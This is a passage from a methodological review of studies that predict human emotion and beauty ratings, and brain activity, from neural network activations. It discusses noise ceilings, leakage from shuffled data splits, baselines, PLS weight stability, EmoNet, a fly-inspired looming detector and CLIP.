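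If the two halves correlate at 0.80, the reliability is 1.6/1.8, or 0.889, and the ceiling is 0.943. An observed correlation of 0.75 is then 80% of the ceiling. Squaring 0.75 and dividing by 0.889 shows that the predictions account for 63% of the explainable variance. Both percentages describe the same result, so a reader needs to know which one a paper reports.

Conwell and colleagues divide the squared correlation by the square of the reliability instead of the reliability itself, which gives higher scores. In the example, the score would be 71% instead of 63%, and a perfect model would score 112.5%. The choice makes almost no difference for the 900 OASIS photographs, where the reliabilities are between 0.96 and 0.99. But Conwell and colleagues also used a second image set with beauty ratings, where the reliability is 0.862. Their average for object-recognition networks on that set is 61%,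 and dividing by the plain reliability would lower it to about 52%. In their published figures, the networks predict beauty better in the second set than in OASIS, where they score 57%, but the usual division would reverse that order.

The ceiling also assumes that the two halves have independent errors. If everyone saw the photographs in the same order, or if all the raters were Americans recruited from the same website, the effects would appear in both halves and the formula would count them as true values. Researchers have to compute the ceiling the same way as the score. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with brain recordings, doesn't divide by a benchmark's published ceilings because the benchmark averages its scores differently.

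A network's accuracy can also be compared with how well one person's ratings match the average of everyone else's. This is a much easier standard to meet, since a single person's ratings are noisier than an average and include that person's own taste. For arousal, the typical person in Conwell and colleagues' study correlates with the rest at 0.48, and the average object-recognition network correlates with the group at 0.69. So a network can agree with the group better than most of its members do and still be far below the ceiling, which is about 0.98 here.

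### New photographs, new raters and new datasets

Holding out photographs tests whether a model generalises to new ones. If it does, researchers can claim that the activations predict how this pool of raters would judge other photographs from a similar collection. The claim doesn't extend to other raters, because the same people supplied both the training and the test ratings.

A researcher can test whether the model generalizes to new raters by fitting it to the mean ratings of half the people and testing it on the other half's ratings of held-out photographs. Success supports a claim about the population the raters came from. For OASIS, that would be Americans who do small paid tasks online, and a claim about people in general would need raters from elsewhere.

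Published confidence intervals often cover only one of these sources of uncertainty. *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* resamples the raters 1,000 times but always uses the same 900 photographs. It reports that one network accounts for 82.7% of the explainable variance in beauty ratings, with an interval from 81.8% to 83.5%. By a standard approximation, the sampling of photographs would add roughly two percentage points of uncertainty in each direction. The published interval is therefore too narrow for a claim about photographs in general.

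The hardest of these tests is to fit the model to one dataset and predict the ratings in another, with different photographs and different people, as Conwell and colleagues also did for beauty. Success suggests that the link between activations and ratings doesn't depend on how one dataset was assembled, though it doesn't establish the mechanism behind that link.

### Leakage

Leakage happens when information about the test ratings gets into the fitting. One cause is near-duplicate items. If two photographs of the same puppy, taken seconds apart, are split between the training and test groups, the model can predict the second rating well just because it was fitted to the first. Keeping near-duplicates in the same group prevents this. The personality study mentioned above similarly kept each of its 410 families together, so that a model couldn't be trained on one sibling and tested on another.

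Choosing the layer by its score on the test photographs also inflates the result. Conwell and colleagues select each network's best layer using the same leave-one-out scores that they report as the result. With 900 photographs, a correlation of 0.66 has a standard error of about 0.02. If a network had 50 equally good layers with independent errors, the best layer's score would be about 0.04 too high. The real inflation is probably smaller, because neighbouring layers make similar errors. The deepest layers also did best quite consistently, so choosing the layer using only the training photographs would usually have led to a similar choice.

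The risk of inflated correlations increases with the number of predictors to choose from. *Network connectivity predicts language processing in healthy adults* used connections between brain regions to predict people's language abilities. When the researchers selected the connections outside the cross-validation loop, the correlations were about three times too large.

The best-documented case of leakage comes from predicting time series of brain activity rather than ratings. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues reported that GPT2-XL, a language model trained to predict the next word, was the best of 43 models at predicting brain responses to language, and that models which predict the next word better also predict brain responses better. They used shuffled splits, which assign individual sentences or moments to training and test groups at random. In one dataset, people read passages of three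 or four sentences in a brain scanner, so the second sentence of a passage could be in the training group and the third in the test group. Brain responses close together in time resemble each other partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so the response to the third sentence is easy to predict from the response to the second.

Hadidi and colleagues tested how much this matters using artificial activations that don't depend on the words in the sentences. They gave each sentence its own column, then blurred the columns slightly within each passage. This gives nearby sentences in a passage similar values, with no overlap between passages. With shuffled splits, these activations predicted brain responses about as well as GPT2-XL or better in all three datasets. They accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one dataset, over 50% in another and nearly all of it in the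 third.

With contiguous splits, which keep whole passages or stories together, the artificial activations scored zero, as their construction guarantees. GPT2-XL's score fell but was still significantly above zero. Its best-scoring layers in the passage-reading data also changed, from the early and late ones to the middle ones. The correlation between the layer scores from the two kinds of split was between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined the activations for each sentence. In their 2024 preprint, Feghhi and colleagues had found a similar reversal, with correlations of −0.93 and −0.76 in the two experiments that make up this dataset. So leakage can change which layer or model appears best, as well as making every score too high. With contiguous splits, the link between how well a model predicts the next word and how well it predicts brain activity was no longer significant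 among models that take context into account.

This criticism has limits. Neighbouring sentences also tend to be about the same topic, so the artificial activations probably pick up some real effects of language. The conclusions apply to three fairly small datasets, and Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies on other datasets and found only one that had shuffled. But only one of the eight studies they found that did shuffle clearly said so, which makes the problem hard for readers to spot.

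*LITcoder* (2025), a software library for encoding models, reports the same pattern in two collections of brain responses to stories. Shuffled splits scored highest, contiguous splits lower, and removing the samples at the boundaries between groups reduced the leakage further. A signed-off review of the preprint behind the 2026 paper, posted in *Open reviews* (2025), notes that shuffling causes this problem in almost any time series.

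When people move a slider while watching a film, their ratings one second apart are nearly identical, and so are the frames. Randomly splitting these moments into training and test sets would make almost any network appear to predict the ratings well, so researchers should hold out whole scenes or, better, whole films. A random split is much safer for separate photographs if each person sees them in a different random order.

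### Baselines a result should beat

A high score on a clean test doesn't show that the network's training or later layers contributed to it. To test whether they did, researchers need to run the same regression on simpler predictors.

| Baseline | What the regression receives | What it means if the network does no better |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Raw colour values | The network's processing adds nothing useful |
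| Low-level image statistics | Brightness, contrast, colour, density of edges | Simple visual properties, such as sunshine, are enough |
| Untrained network | Activations from the same network with random connection strengths | Training adds nothing useful |
| Words | Names of the things in the photograph | Knowing what the photograph shows is enough |

The untrained network is a particularly useful comparison because it has the same number of units and arrangement of layers as the trained one. Conwell and colleagues made this comparison for all 72 object-recognition networks, and no untrained version outperformed its trained counterpart on any rating. In the rat study from the previous section, by contrast, an untrained network reproduced the main results for rendered objects. For a comparison based on words, *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks* counted the words in machine-written captions,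 and these counts explained about 19% of the explainable variance in beauty ratings.

An untrained network can also predict well for uninteresting reasons. GPT2-XL with random connection strengths predicts brain responses to sentences above chance, and Schrimpf and colleagues took this as a sign that the design of such networks is itself brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues traced how the random network could carry information about sentence length. One of its steps turns inputs that average zero into outputs that average slightly above zero, so the sum of the activations over a sentence grows with the number of words. Hadidi and colleagues found that position in the text and the rate of words accounted for over 98% of the variance the untrained network explained. Those two measures, together with fixed numerical codes for word meanings in one of the datasets, also accounted for over 80% of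 what the trained network explained.

To measure how much a network adds to a baseline, rather than whether it beats the baseline, researchers fit the two together. Suppose the network alone has a held-out R² of 0.45 for pleasantness, image statistics alone have 0.20, and the two together have 0.50. The network then adds 0.30 to the image statistics, which is two thirds of its own 0.45. Image statistics can account for the other third.

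This comparison is only fair if the baseline has the same chances to fit the data as the network. Hadidi and colleagues tried 48 settings for their artificial activations because GPT2-XL has 48 layers to choose from. They also used ridge regression with a separate penalty for each set of predictors. With a single penalty, a baseline with five columns could contribute very little next to a layer with thousands.

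### How many items stable weights need

A model can predict well even though its weights would change substantially with a new sample of photographs. Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulations in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*. They generated pairs of data tables with known true weights and correlations, drew samples of different sizes, and checked how closely canonical correlation and PLS recovered these values. They had studies of brains and behaviour in mind, so their samples represented people and their features were the columns of both tables.

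When the true correlation was 0.3, canonical correlation needed about 50 samples per feature to detect the link 90% of the time and keep the errors in its strength and weights below 10%. PLS needed more. A typical study in that field has about five samples per feature. With too few samples, the correlation was too high in the fitted data and too low by a similar amount under cross-validation, so a properly cross-validated score from a small study is, if anything, an underestimate.

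PLS had a further problem in small samples. Its weights were often similar from one sample to the next but wrong, because they drifted towards the first principal component. In the two-unit example from the previous section, unit A varies three times as widely as unit B. If the ratings were pure noise, A's chance covariance with them would typically be three times B's, and so would its weight. Every new sample would pull the weights towards A, and a researcher could easily mistake that consistency for a finding.

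Results on real data were similar. With brain scans and behavioural measures from about 1,000 people, each reduced to 100 principal components, the weights were still unstable for canonical correlation and only moderately stable for PLS. With 20,000 people, the weights became stable for both methods. Helmer and colleagues also collected 100 published canonical correlations and found that the number of samples per feature alone predicted 83% of the variance in their size, which suggests that many of them mostly reflect overfitting. Statistical significance is weak evidence that a component is stable. *Comparing the stability and reproducibility of brain-behavior relationships* found a significant component linking brain structure to behavioural problems in more than 9,000 children, but the component was not consistently stable or reproducible.

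None of these studies relates network activations to ratings, so their numbers don't apply directly here. At 50 samples per unit, VGG16's 4,096 units would require about 205,000 photographs, and OASIS has 900. This overestimates the number needed, because activations often predict ratings much more strongly than 0.3, and stronger relationships require fewer samples. Reducing the units to a few dozen principal components first would also lower the number, but it could discard information the ratings depend on.

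A sample of 900 photographs can be large enough to estimate a correlation of 0.66 but far too small to identify which units produce it. Researchers who want to interpret the weights should fit PLS separately to two halves of the photographs and compare the weights. They should also check how closely both sets resemble the first principal component, since two sets of PLS weights can agree only because both are close to that component.

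## The view that a predictive network is a candidate mechanism

Researchers who treat predictive networks as candidate mechanisms look for more than a successful regression. They take a network most seriously if it learned a task that people or other animals also face, without access to the human data it is later used to predict. They use PLS only afterwards, to map the network's activations to ratings or brain responses.

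### The argument from the training task

Evolution and learning have shaped animals' brains to recognise food and avoid oncoming objects. A network trained on one of these tasks has to find its own solution. If the task is hard, there may be only a few workable solutions, so a network and a brain that both succeed are fairly likely to have found similar ones. Success at an easy task is much weaker evidence that they work similarly. In the rat study described earlier, a simple classifier performed the rats' task almost perfectly using only the first layer's activations, so many quite different systems could have done it.

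The argument also depends on why the network's activations agree with human ratings. A network trained to detect collisions was not trained to track how people feel about a film clip, so its activations could have been unrelated to those feelings. If they are related, that supports the hypothesis.

Thieu, Ayzenberg and colleagues (2024) reason this way in *Visual looming is a primitive for human emotion*. They hypothesize that looming, the sight of an object approaching the viewer, contributes to human emotion through computations that many species share. If so, a network trained to detect collisions should predict activity in part of the midbrain, blinking in infants, and adults' reports of their own feelings. A wrong model would be unlikely to predict three such different measurements well.

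How surprising it would be depends on how well the rival explanations do. If $M$ is the claim that network and person share a mechanism and $D$ is the good prediction, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(M\mid D)}{P(\text{not }M\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid M)}{P(D\mid \text{not }M)}\times\frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not }M)}$$

To use invented numbers, suppose a researcher starts out 20% confident in a shared mechanism, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose a network with the same mechanism would predict this well 90% of the time, and a network with a different one 60% of the time. The good prediction then multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises confidence to only about 27%. If just 9% of networks with a different mechanism would predict this well, the odds increase tenfold and confidence rises to 71%. A high correlation therefore isn't enough by itself, because the researcher also needs to know how often networks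 with a different mechanism would do as well.

Pleasantness ratings don't seem to have been very hard to predict. The 72 object-recognition networks in Conwell and colleagues' study predicted them well on average, and these networks can't all have the same mechanism in every detail. A supporter of the candidate-mechanism view could reply that the networks share the relevant part of the mechanism, since they all learned to recognise objects. But this makes the hypothesis vaguer, because the hypothesis no longer identifies a particular computation.

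The regression also weakens the argument. Researchers don't fit the network to the human data, but they do fit the PLS weights to those data. With thousands of units, PLS may find combinations that predict the human data but play no part in the network's own task. The argument is therefore stronger for a small network than for a large one, and strongest when researchers predict the human data directly from the network's output, such as its estimated probability of a collision.

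### EmoNet and the labels it learned from

EmoNet classifies pictures by the emotion they evoke. Kragel, Reddan and colleagues made it for *Emotion schemas are embedded in the human visual system* (2019) by retraining AlexNet, an object-recognition network, to sort images into 20 categories such as horror, craving and amusement. The labels came from Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner's collection of short video clips, for which viewers had reported the emotions each clip evoked.

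Kragel and colleagues then tested the network on more than 25,000 images. According to CU Boulder's announcement of the study, *A computer system that knows how you feel* (2019), EmoNet consistently identified 11 of the 20 categories. It did best on craving and sexual desire, at over 95% accuracy, and did worse on confusion, awe and surprise. It also sorted film trailers into romantic comedy, action and horror, and was right about three-quarters of the time. Guessing would be right one-third of the time if the genres were equally common.

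Some of the network's responses show how simple its visual cues can be. It labelled a black screen "anxiety" and a plain red one "craving". It labelled a picture of puppies "amusement", but a picture of exactly two puppies "romance". Presumably the clips that people labelled anxious were often dark, and the romantic ones often showed two figures close together. People may use such cues as well, but they wouldn't label a picture romantic just because it showed two puppies.

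The test most relevant to this subject used the International Affective Picture System (IAPS), a separate set of standard emotional photographs with ratings of valence and arousal. EmoNet has no output for either rating. According to a later study by another group, *Occipital-temporal cortical tuning to semantic and affective features of natural images*, the EmoNet researchers predicted both from the output layer, which holds the 20 emotion categories. Training, in which the network learned categories from labelled images, was therefore separate from predicting the ratings. Latent-variable regression has a role only in the prediction step, where a fitted combination of activations yields a rating.

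The second step can predict valence ratings without any mechanism for pleasantness. Suppose people give horrifying pictures an average valence of 2 and joyful ones an average of 8. If the network assigns a new picture a 70% probability of horror and 30% of joy, the weighted average is 3.8. This could be close to the picture's actual rating, but only because people who call something horrifying also tend to call it unpleasant. The network learned to classify pictures as horrifying from human labels, and the regression linked that category to unpleasantness.

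Kragel and colleagues found that a mixture of features related to disgust, horror, sadness and fear was highly predictive of unpleasant, arousing experiences. They suggest that valence and arousal may be built out of category-specific features. Many psychologists assume the opposite order, in which people first have a general feeling of pleasantness or excitement and then interpret it as a specific emotion. The regression can't show whether the brain computes the categories or the general feeling first, because if horror goes with unpleasantness, researchers can predict the ratings from the categories but could also use the ratings to help predict the categories.

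The argument from the training task therefore applies only partly to EmoNet. People do judge whether a scene is frightening, and the network was not trained on the IAPS ratings. But it was trained on people's reports of their emotions, so some agreement with other people's emotional ratings is expected.

It is also unclear how much the emotion training contributed to EmoNet's predictions. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* reports units selective for emotion in every layer of VGG16, a network trained only to recognise objects. The selectivity was stronger in deeper layers and did not appear when the connection strengths were random. Learning to recognise objects can therefore produce features related to emotion, and AlexNet probably had some of them before Kragel and colleagues retrained it. Researchers have to compare EmoNet with the original AlexNet on the same ratings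 before they can credit the emotion training with EmoNet's predictions.

The 2019 paper also compares EmoNet with brain activity. The researchers scanned 18 people while they looked at 112 images for four seconds each, and found that patterns in the visual cortex corresponded to EmoNet's category outputs. Kragel told CU Boulder that EmoNet had therefore learned to represent emotions in a biologically plausible way, without being explicitly trained to do so. The correspondence doesn't show that people's ratings depend on those cortical patterns.

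### From EmoNet to the amygdala

Jang and Kragel (2025), in *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, use EmoNet as one part of a larger candidate mechanism. The amygdala is a cluster of nuclei deep in the brain that contributes to emotion and motivation, and in primates it gets most of its information about the surroundings through the visual cortex. Jang and Kragel use EmoNet to represent the visual cortex and PLS to estimate what the amygdala does with EmoNet's output. They regard the accuracy of such a model as a measure of how well researchers understand the brain region, which is a strong version of the view discussed here.

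The brain data came from 20 people who had watched the film *500 Days of Summer* in a scanner. Jang and Kragel ran every fifth frame through EmoNet and recorded the 4,096 activations in its second-to-last layer. They adjusted these for the delay between brain activity and the blood-flow signal that the scanner measures. For each viewer, they then fitted a PLS regression with 20 components to predict the signal at about 250 points in the amygdala. They chose the number of components in advance and tried no others. This kept them from picking whichever number gave the best results, but the study doesn't show how much the results depend on that choice.

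On held-out moments, the average correlation between predicted and measured activity was about 0.05 in the amygdala, about 0.07 in the inferotemporal cortex (a later stage of visual processing), and about 0.22 in early visual cortex. These correlations are for brain activity, and human ratings are not used until the next step.

Jang and Kragel applied the fitted weights to EmoNet's activations for two sets of rated photographs, IAPS and the 900 OASIS photographs of the running example. This gave a predicted amygdala response to each photograph, although nobody in the study was scanned while looking at it. They tested whether the predictions varied with the human ratings, controlling for colour and for coarse and fine spatial detail. On average, the predicted response rose with valence (a coefficient of 0.0097, p = 0.005) but not detectably with arousal (0.0011, p = 0.74). It also rose with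 fine spatial detail (0.0246, p = 0.004), which has no obvious connection with how pleasant a picture is.

The rise with valence combines two opposite trends. When Jang and Kragel analysed the unpleasant photographs separately, the predicted response increased as the pictures became more unpleasant, whereas among neutral and pleasant photographs it increased as they became more pleasant. Overall, the model responds somewhat more strongly to pleasant pictures.

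The study shows that a weighted sum of EmoNet's activations, with weights fitted to amygdala recordings, varies with people's ratings of pictures that were not in the film. Jang and Kragel conclude that one function of the amygdala is to transform visual input into representations related to valence, but the result could arise in other ways. EmoNet was trained on emotion labels, so its activations already carry information about valence before the amygdala weights are applied. When the researchers repeated the analysis with weights fitted to visual cortex, the association with valence was about twice as strong (0.0201), and there was also an association with arousal (0.0130). If the amygdala were selecting the emotionally important part of the visual signal, one might expect its model to follow the ratings more closely than the visual cortex model does.

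Leakage may also have inflated the held-out score for the film. Jang and Kragel divided the moments of the film into five groups at random, which allows the same leakage as the shuffled splits in the language studies. About 96% of the test moments have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. The correlation for the amygdala is so small that even a little leakage could account for much of it. Significance across 20 viewers doesn't rule this out, because leakage raises every viewer's score.

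The photographs weren't in the film, so this leakage can't directly inflate the association with valence. But the conclusion about the amygdala depends on the weights reflecting real responses to what was on the screen. All 20 people watched the same scenes in the same order. If the scanner signal drifted in a similar way for everyone, and the look of the film changed along with it, the viewers would end up with similar weights for a reason unrelated to emotion. Using 20 viewers is a reasonable test of whether a result generalises to other people, but it provides no evidence about other films. Jang and Kragel say that future studies need different films, and that this one, a romantic comedy, may not have provoked much acute fear.

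### A collision detector modelled on the fly

The network Thieu and colleagues used fits the argument from the training task much better than EmoNet does. Other researchers had designed it to resemble a type of neuron in the fruit fly's visual system and trained it, without emotion labels, to tell whether an object was on a collision course.

The network is also very small. Its input is optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture is moving, split into four directions. A single filter slides across the picture and responds to motion outward from a centre, which an approaching object produces as its edges expand. It produces one activation at each of 256 positions. A final step sets negative activations to zero, sums the rest and converts the total into a probability of collision. Thieu and colleagues adapted the network to ordinary video without retraining the filter. They point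 out that the networks researchers usually compare with the brain have on the order of ten million more parameters.

The first test concerned the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps animals turn towards things or away from them. Fifteen adults had watched rotating wedges and expanding or contracting rings in a scanner. Thieu and colleagues used PLS to predict each person's colliculus activity from the network's activations, with weights fitted to the other 14 people. For expanding rings, the correlation was 0.119, which was 99% of the noise ceiling. The ceiling, set by how well the other people's average activity predicted the remaining person's, was only about 0.12. The network did about as well as possible with these recordings, but with such a low ceiling, other models could easily do equally well.

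Comparing a regression fitted to all four displays with one fitted only to expanding rings was more informative. For expanding rings, the specialised version predicted the colliculus better by 0.046. Specialising on the other displays helped less. The primary visual cortex, which responds to motion in general, showed a similar advantage, but it was relatively smaller after the researchers adjusted for the different noise ceilings. This is what one would expect if the colliculus responded particularly to expansion.

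The second test was whether the network could predict blinking. Fifty-eight infants between six and twelve months old watched pictures of snakes, spiders, butterflies and rabbits expand at six speeds, as if the animal were approaching. The researchers counted the infants' blinks during each video frame and compared the count with the network's collision probability for that frame. Infants blinked more when the probability was higher. The researchers then used the collision probability alone to distinguish frames with five or more blinks from the rest, and got an AUROC of 0.902, which means that a randomly chosen high-blink frame had a higher collision probability than a randomly chosen other frame about 90% of the time.

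This test used the network's own output, so it did not require fitting a large set of weights to the infants' behaviour. However, the blinks were concentrated near the end of the videos, when the picture was largest. Many quantities increase towards the end of such a video, and any of them would predict blinking to some degree. The network also separated high-blink frames better in the faster videos. This is harder to explain by picture size alone, but it is not strong evidence (p = 0.046).

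Two older formulas illustrate this concern. One, tau, is the size of an approaching object's image divided by how fast the image is growing. If the image is 10 degrees wide and growing by 5 degrees a second, the object will arrive in about two seconds at a steady speed. The other, eta, also depends on size and growth, but it peaks shortly before contact and then falls. Both predicted the infants' blinking well. Tau's coefficient was slightly larger than the network's (0.493 against 0.427), although the two are comparable only if they were on the same scale.

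Combining the formulas with the network improved the prediction further, so the network had not captured all the information in the formulas. But for the colliculus, adding tau and eta to the network made no significant difference, and Thieu and colleagues report that the network was the only candidate to predict the response to expansion. The blinking results support the idea that infants respond to some measure of optical expansion, but they don't establish that infants compute it the way the network does.

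### Does looming predict how people feel?

Only the third test involved adults' ratings. Thieu and colleagues used the Cowen and Keltner clips, which 853 people had rated, about ten per clip. Each person chose the emotions a clip evoked and rated its valence and arousal on nine-point scales. The researchers calculated how quickly each of the 256 activations rose or fell during a clip and used these slopes as predictors.

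The researchers used PLS more narrowly here than the paper's title might suggest. They trained a PLS classifier to identify clips in which something approached the camera, which one of them, Philip Kragel, had marked by hand. They fitted it to 1,315 clips and tested it on 332 others, where the AUROC was 0.739. So the slopes contained information about looming in ordinary video, although the result is modest for a network whose only task is detecting approach. One difficulty may be that a camera moving forward also makes everything in view expand.

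To predict emotions from the same slopes, Thieu and colleagues used a different method, linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sums that best separate the categories. With 20 categories, it classified 16.9% of the held-out clips correctly (about 56 clips), against 13.0% by chance (about 43). Chance is above 5% because some categories are much more common than others. The improvement was statistically significant, but the network is of very little use for finding out what people felt while watching a clip.

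The link to arousal comes from a third method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares two systems by which items are similar in each. The researchers measured how much the classifier's outputs differed for each of the 190 pairs of emotion categories. They then tested whether pairs that differed more also differed more in people's ratings, after adjusting for the pairs' differences in EmoNet. The partial correlation was significant for arousal (0.169, p = 0.015) but not for fear (0.110) or valence (0.047).

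Thieu and colleagues conclude that looming computations relate mainly to arousal, and they caution against assuming that whatever makes people flinch also makes them afraid. The evidence for singling out arousal is weak. With 190 pairs, each correlation has a standard error of at least 0.07, so the gap between 0.169 and 0.110 could easily be chance. The analysis also compares whole categories of emotion rather than predicting how arousing a given clip is. It adjusts for what individual frames look like, but not for the total amount of movement. If clips with a lot of movement are more arousing whether or not anything is approaching, a much simpler motion detector could produce the same correlation.

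Thieu and colleagues write that their simple network "explains motor and experiential components of human emotion", but for the experiential component they show a small but statistically reliable association. They note that the looming systems of flies and vertebrates appear to carry out similar computations but don't have a common anatomical origin. To show more, they say, researchers would have to model the inputs, computations and outputs of vertebrate circuits themselves, such as the colliculus. Their claim concerns a shared computation, so different wiring in flies and people doesn't refute it.

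### When object recognition predicts more

In a follow-up study, *The human superior colliculus encodes looming- and object-related visual threat*, Thieu and Kragel (2025) compared the looming network with AlexNet. They scanned 37 adults watching 91 clips of dogs, cats, frogs, spiders and food, some of which showed an object approaching. The participants afterwards rated each clip for valence, arousal and fear. The researchers predicted colliculus activity from each network using PLS with 40 components, so that the two models would be about equally complex.

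AlexNet's predictions correlated better with colliculus activity than the looming network's did, averaging 0.120 against 0.080. When each network was adjusted for the other, the correlations fell to 0.107 and 0.027, so the looming network still made a small contribution of its own.

Thieu and Kragel then used the predicted colliculus responses to predict the ratings. The weights on the activations therefore came from brain data, and only the last step was fitted to the ratings. The table compares the resulting partial correlations with those from 2024.

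| Rating | Looming, 2024 | Looming, 2025 | Object features, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.169 | 0.086 | 0.216 |
| Fear | 0.110 (not significant) | 0.116 | 0.224 |
| Valence | 0.047 (not significant) | 0.100 | 0.238 |

The two studies measured different things, since the 2024 figures compare pairs of emotion categories and the 2025 figures come from people's ratings of single clips. Even so, the newer study shows no sign that looming is specially tied to arousal. Looming correlated slightly more strongly with fear than with arousal, and the confidence intervals for all three ratings overlap. The choice of clips may partly explain this, since looming is more likely to be linked with fear in a set that includes approaching spiders than in a broad collection of online videos.

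The object features are a bigger problem for the argument from the training task. AlexNet was trained to name objects, which has no direct connection with avoiding collisions, yet it predicted both colliculus activity and the ratings better than the network trained on the supposedly relevant task. Thieu and Kragel interpret this as evidence that the colliculus also receives information about objects from the cortex, and such connections exist in other primates. In their account, the two networks describe different parts of one system for detecting threats.

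That is plausible, and it fits the common experience that an approaching spider is worse than an approaching plate of food. But it makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy. The 2024 version would have been hard to defend if the collision detector had failed to predict colliculus responses. A version with two networks is compatible with success by either, and a researcher could keep adding networks whenever they improve the fit. The signals from the two networks also weren't cleanly separate. Using the colliculus responses predicted by the looming network, the researchers could identify which of the five kinds of object was in a clip with 37.0% accuracy, not far below the 43.7% they achieved with AlexNet. Frogs and spiders move differently from plates of food, so the output of a network that processes only motion can still contain information about which object is shown.

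## The view that prediction shows what information is enough

AlexNet's success with these clips weakens the argument from the training task, but not the more modest claim that if a network with no feelings and no training on ratings predicts how people rate a set of pictures, its activations contain enough information to do so. People may or may not use the same information when they rate the pictures.

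Suppose a blindfolded buyer scores melons by smell, and riper melons also tend to be yellower. A camera that measures only yellowness will predict her scores quite well, although she never saw the melons. *Projecting Beauty* (2026), which reviews work on predicting beauty ratings from image networks, describes claims such as "colour is enough to predict her scores" as claims about "statistical recoverability".

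An image file also contains enough information to recover the ratings, so the claim is interesting only because a weighted sum of activations can recover them. *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* calls this "representational sufficiency". If the regression predicts well, the brain would need only features like the network's and one weighted sum to produce the ratings, though it might do something more sophisticated or quite different.

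### Networks that see and do not feel

Conwell and colleagues wanted to separate perception from two other processes that psychologists think contribute to feelings about pictures: bodily changes, such as a faster heartbeat, and thinking about what the picture means. Experimenters can't switch these off in a person, but a vision network has no body and, on the researchers' account, no deliberate thought. Any success it has at predicting those feelings must therefore come from visual features.

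The researchers counted 160 of the study's 180 networks as purely visual. They used the 900 OASIS photographs, rated for arousal, valence and beauty, and a second set of images of art, faces, landscapes and buildings, rated only for beauty. The results section lists 562 images in the second set, but the methods section lists 512. *Affectless Visual Machines Explain a Majority of Variance in Human Visual Affect* (Graham, Conwell and colleagues, 2024), a short version of the same study, also gives 512.

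Some layers have far more activations than a regression can easily handle, so the researchers compressed each large layer's activations into 5,830 random weighted sums. They took that number from a theorem showing that, for 900 photographs, 5,830 sums are enough to keep the squared distance between any two photographs within about 10% of its original value. They then used ridge regression to predict the mean ratings from the compressed activations.

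This is ridge regression rather than PLS, but the inference is the same. To show that the information is enough, researchers only need to find a weighted sum of the activations, by any method, that predicts the ratings of held-out items. Failing to find one is less informative, because a different method or more photographs might produce a better sum.

The table gives the averages for the 72 object-recognition networks. The fourth column divides by the reliability, as described in the section on predictive validity.

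| Ratings | Correlation | Explainable variance, as published | Explainable variance, usual division | Raters who match the group less well than the networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal, OASIS | 0.69 | 51% | 49% | 78% |
| Valence, OASIS | 0.66 | 45% | 45% | 17% |
| Beauty, OASIS | 0.75 | 57% | 56% | 74% |
| Beauty, second set | 0.67 | 61% | 52% | 100% |

The paper's title refers to "a majority of variance", which is borderline for the typical object-recognition network. The average of the four rows is about 54% as published and 51% with the usual division, and valence is below half either way. Valence is also the only rating on which most people match the group better than the networks do.

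The best purely visual network does much better. It is a version of the ConvNeXt design, trained to recognise objects in 14 million images, and it explains 73% of the explainable variance on average. Picking the best of 160 networks slightly inflates this figure, but the best network is the relevant one here because the claim requires only one network's activations to contain enough information.

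### Where the information is

Conwell and colleagues also compared networks and layers to find out what makes the ratings recoverable, and found that both training and depth matter. Networks with random connection strengths explained only a small fraction of what trained ones did. The correlation with the ratings rose by 0.42 on average from the first layer to the last, and the best layer for the OASIS photographs was typically about 95% of the way through the network. So the ratings are hard to predict with a weighted sum until the network has done most of its processing.

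The training task also affects how well a network predicts human ratings. The researchers tested 24 networks with the same design, trained on the same 4.5 million pictures of indoor scenes but each on a different task, such as finding edges or estimating depth. The two networks trained to recognise objects and scenes predicted every rating best. But even these two did substantially worse than networks of the same design trained on the more varied ImageNet photographs.

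Conwell and colleagues take these results to mean that the networks predict feelings because they have learned the structure of the visual world from many images. A trained network can relate a new photograph to ones it has processed before, which an untrained network can't do. That seems right as a description of the networks, but there is a more ordinary explanation for the same pattern. The late layers of an object-recognition network are also where a photograph's content is easiest to decode, and people's ratings surely depend on that content.

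### Does language add to vision?

ConvNeXt, the best visual network, explained 73% of the explainable variance, and language might account for some of the rest. OpenAI's CLIP networks learn to match images with their captions, so language shapes their image features even though the part that processes images receives no words. The best CLIP network explained 87% of the explainable variance.

CLIP also learned from 400 million captioned images, roughly 30 times as many images as ConvNeXt. The number of images is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a network trained on a billion images without captions explained only 69%. The kind of image and the captions may also matter. If CLIP learned to match sunsets with the caption "a picture of a beautiful sunset", it had some indirect training on beauty judgements. Conwell and colleagues raise this problem and don't count CLIP as a purely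 visual network.

A fairer test compares networks that have the same design and use the same 15 million captioned images but are trained differently. One version learns from the images alone, one only matches images with captions, and one does both. For beauty ratings of the OASIS photographs, *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks* reports no significant difference between the image-only and caption-matching versions. The version that did both explained 6.7 percentage points more than the image-only version, with an interval from 3.7 to 9.6. Language therefore helps a little when the network also learns from images alone. For comparison, the best of the 18 networks trained without captions or labels explained 75% of the explainable variance in these ratings.

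In the preprint, the researchers also tested language more directly. They passed CLIP's image features to GPT2, a language model, which wrote a caption for each photograph. They then ran each caption through GPT2 without the image features and predicted the beauty ratings from GPT2's activations.

| What the regression receives | Explainable variance in beauty |
|---|---|
| CLIP's image features | 85% |
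| GPT2's activations for the image features | at most 85% |
| GPT2's activations for the caption alone | 39% |
| Best combination of other captions and language models | 60% |

The gap between 85% and 39% depends heavily on who or what writes the caption. With a better captioning system and a different language model, the score rose by about 20 points, and nobody in this study tried captions written by people. GPT2 also produced the caption from CLIP's features, so the caption can't contain more information about the photograph than those features do, and one short sentence was likely to contain much less. This makes the gap hard to interpret as the part of beauty that people can't put into words, although the researchers suggest that a gap of this kind could measure it. They acknowledge that some descriptions convey beauty better than others.

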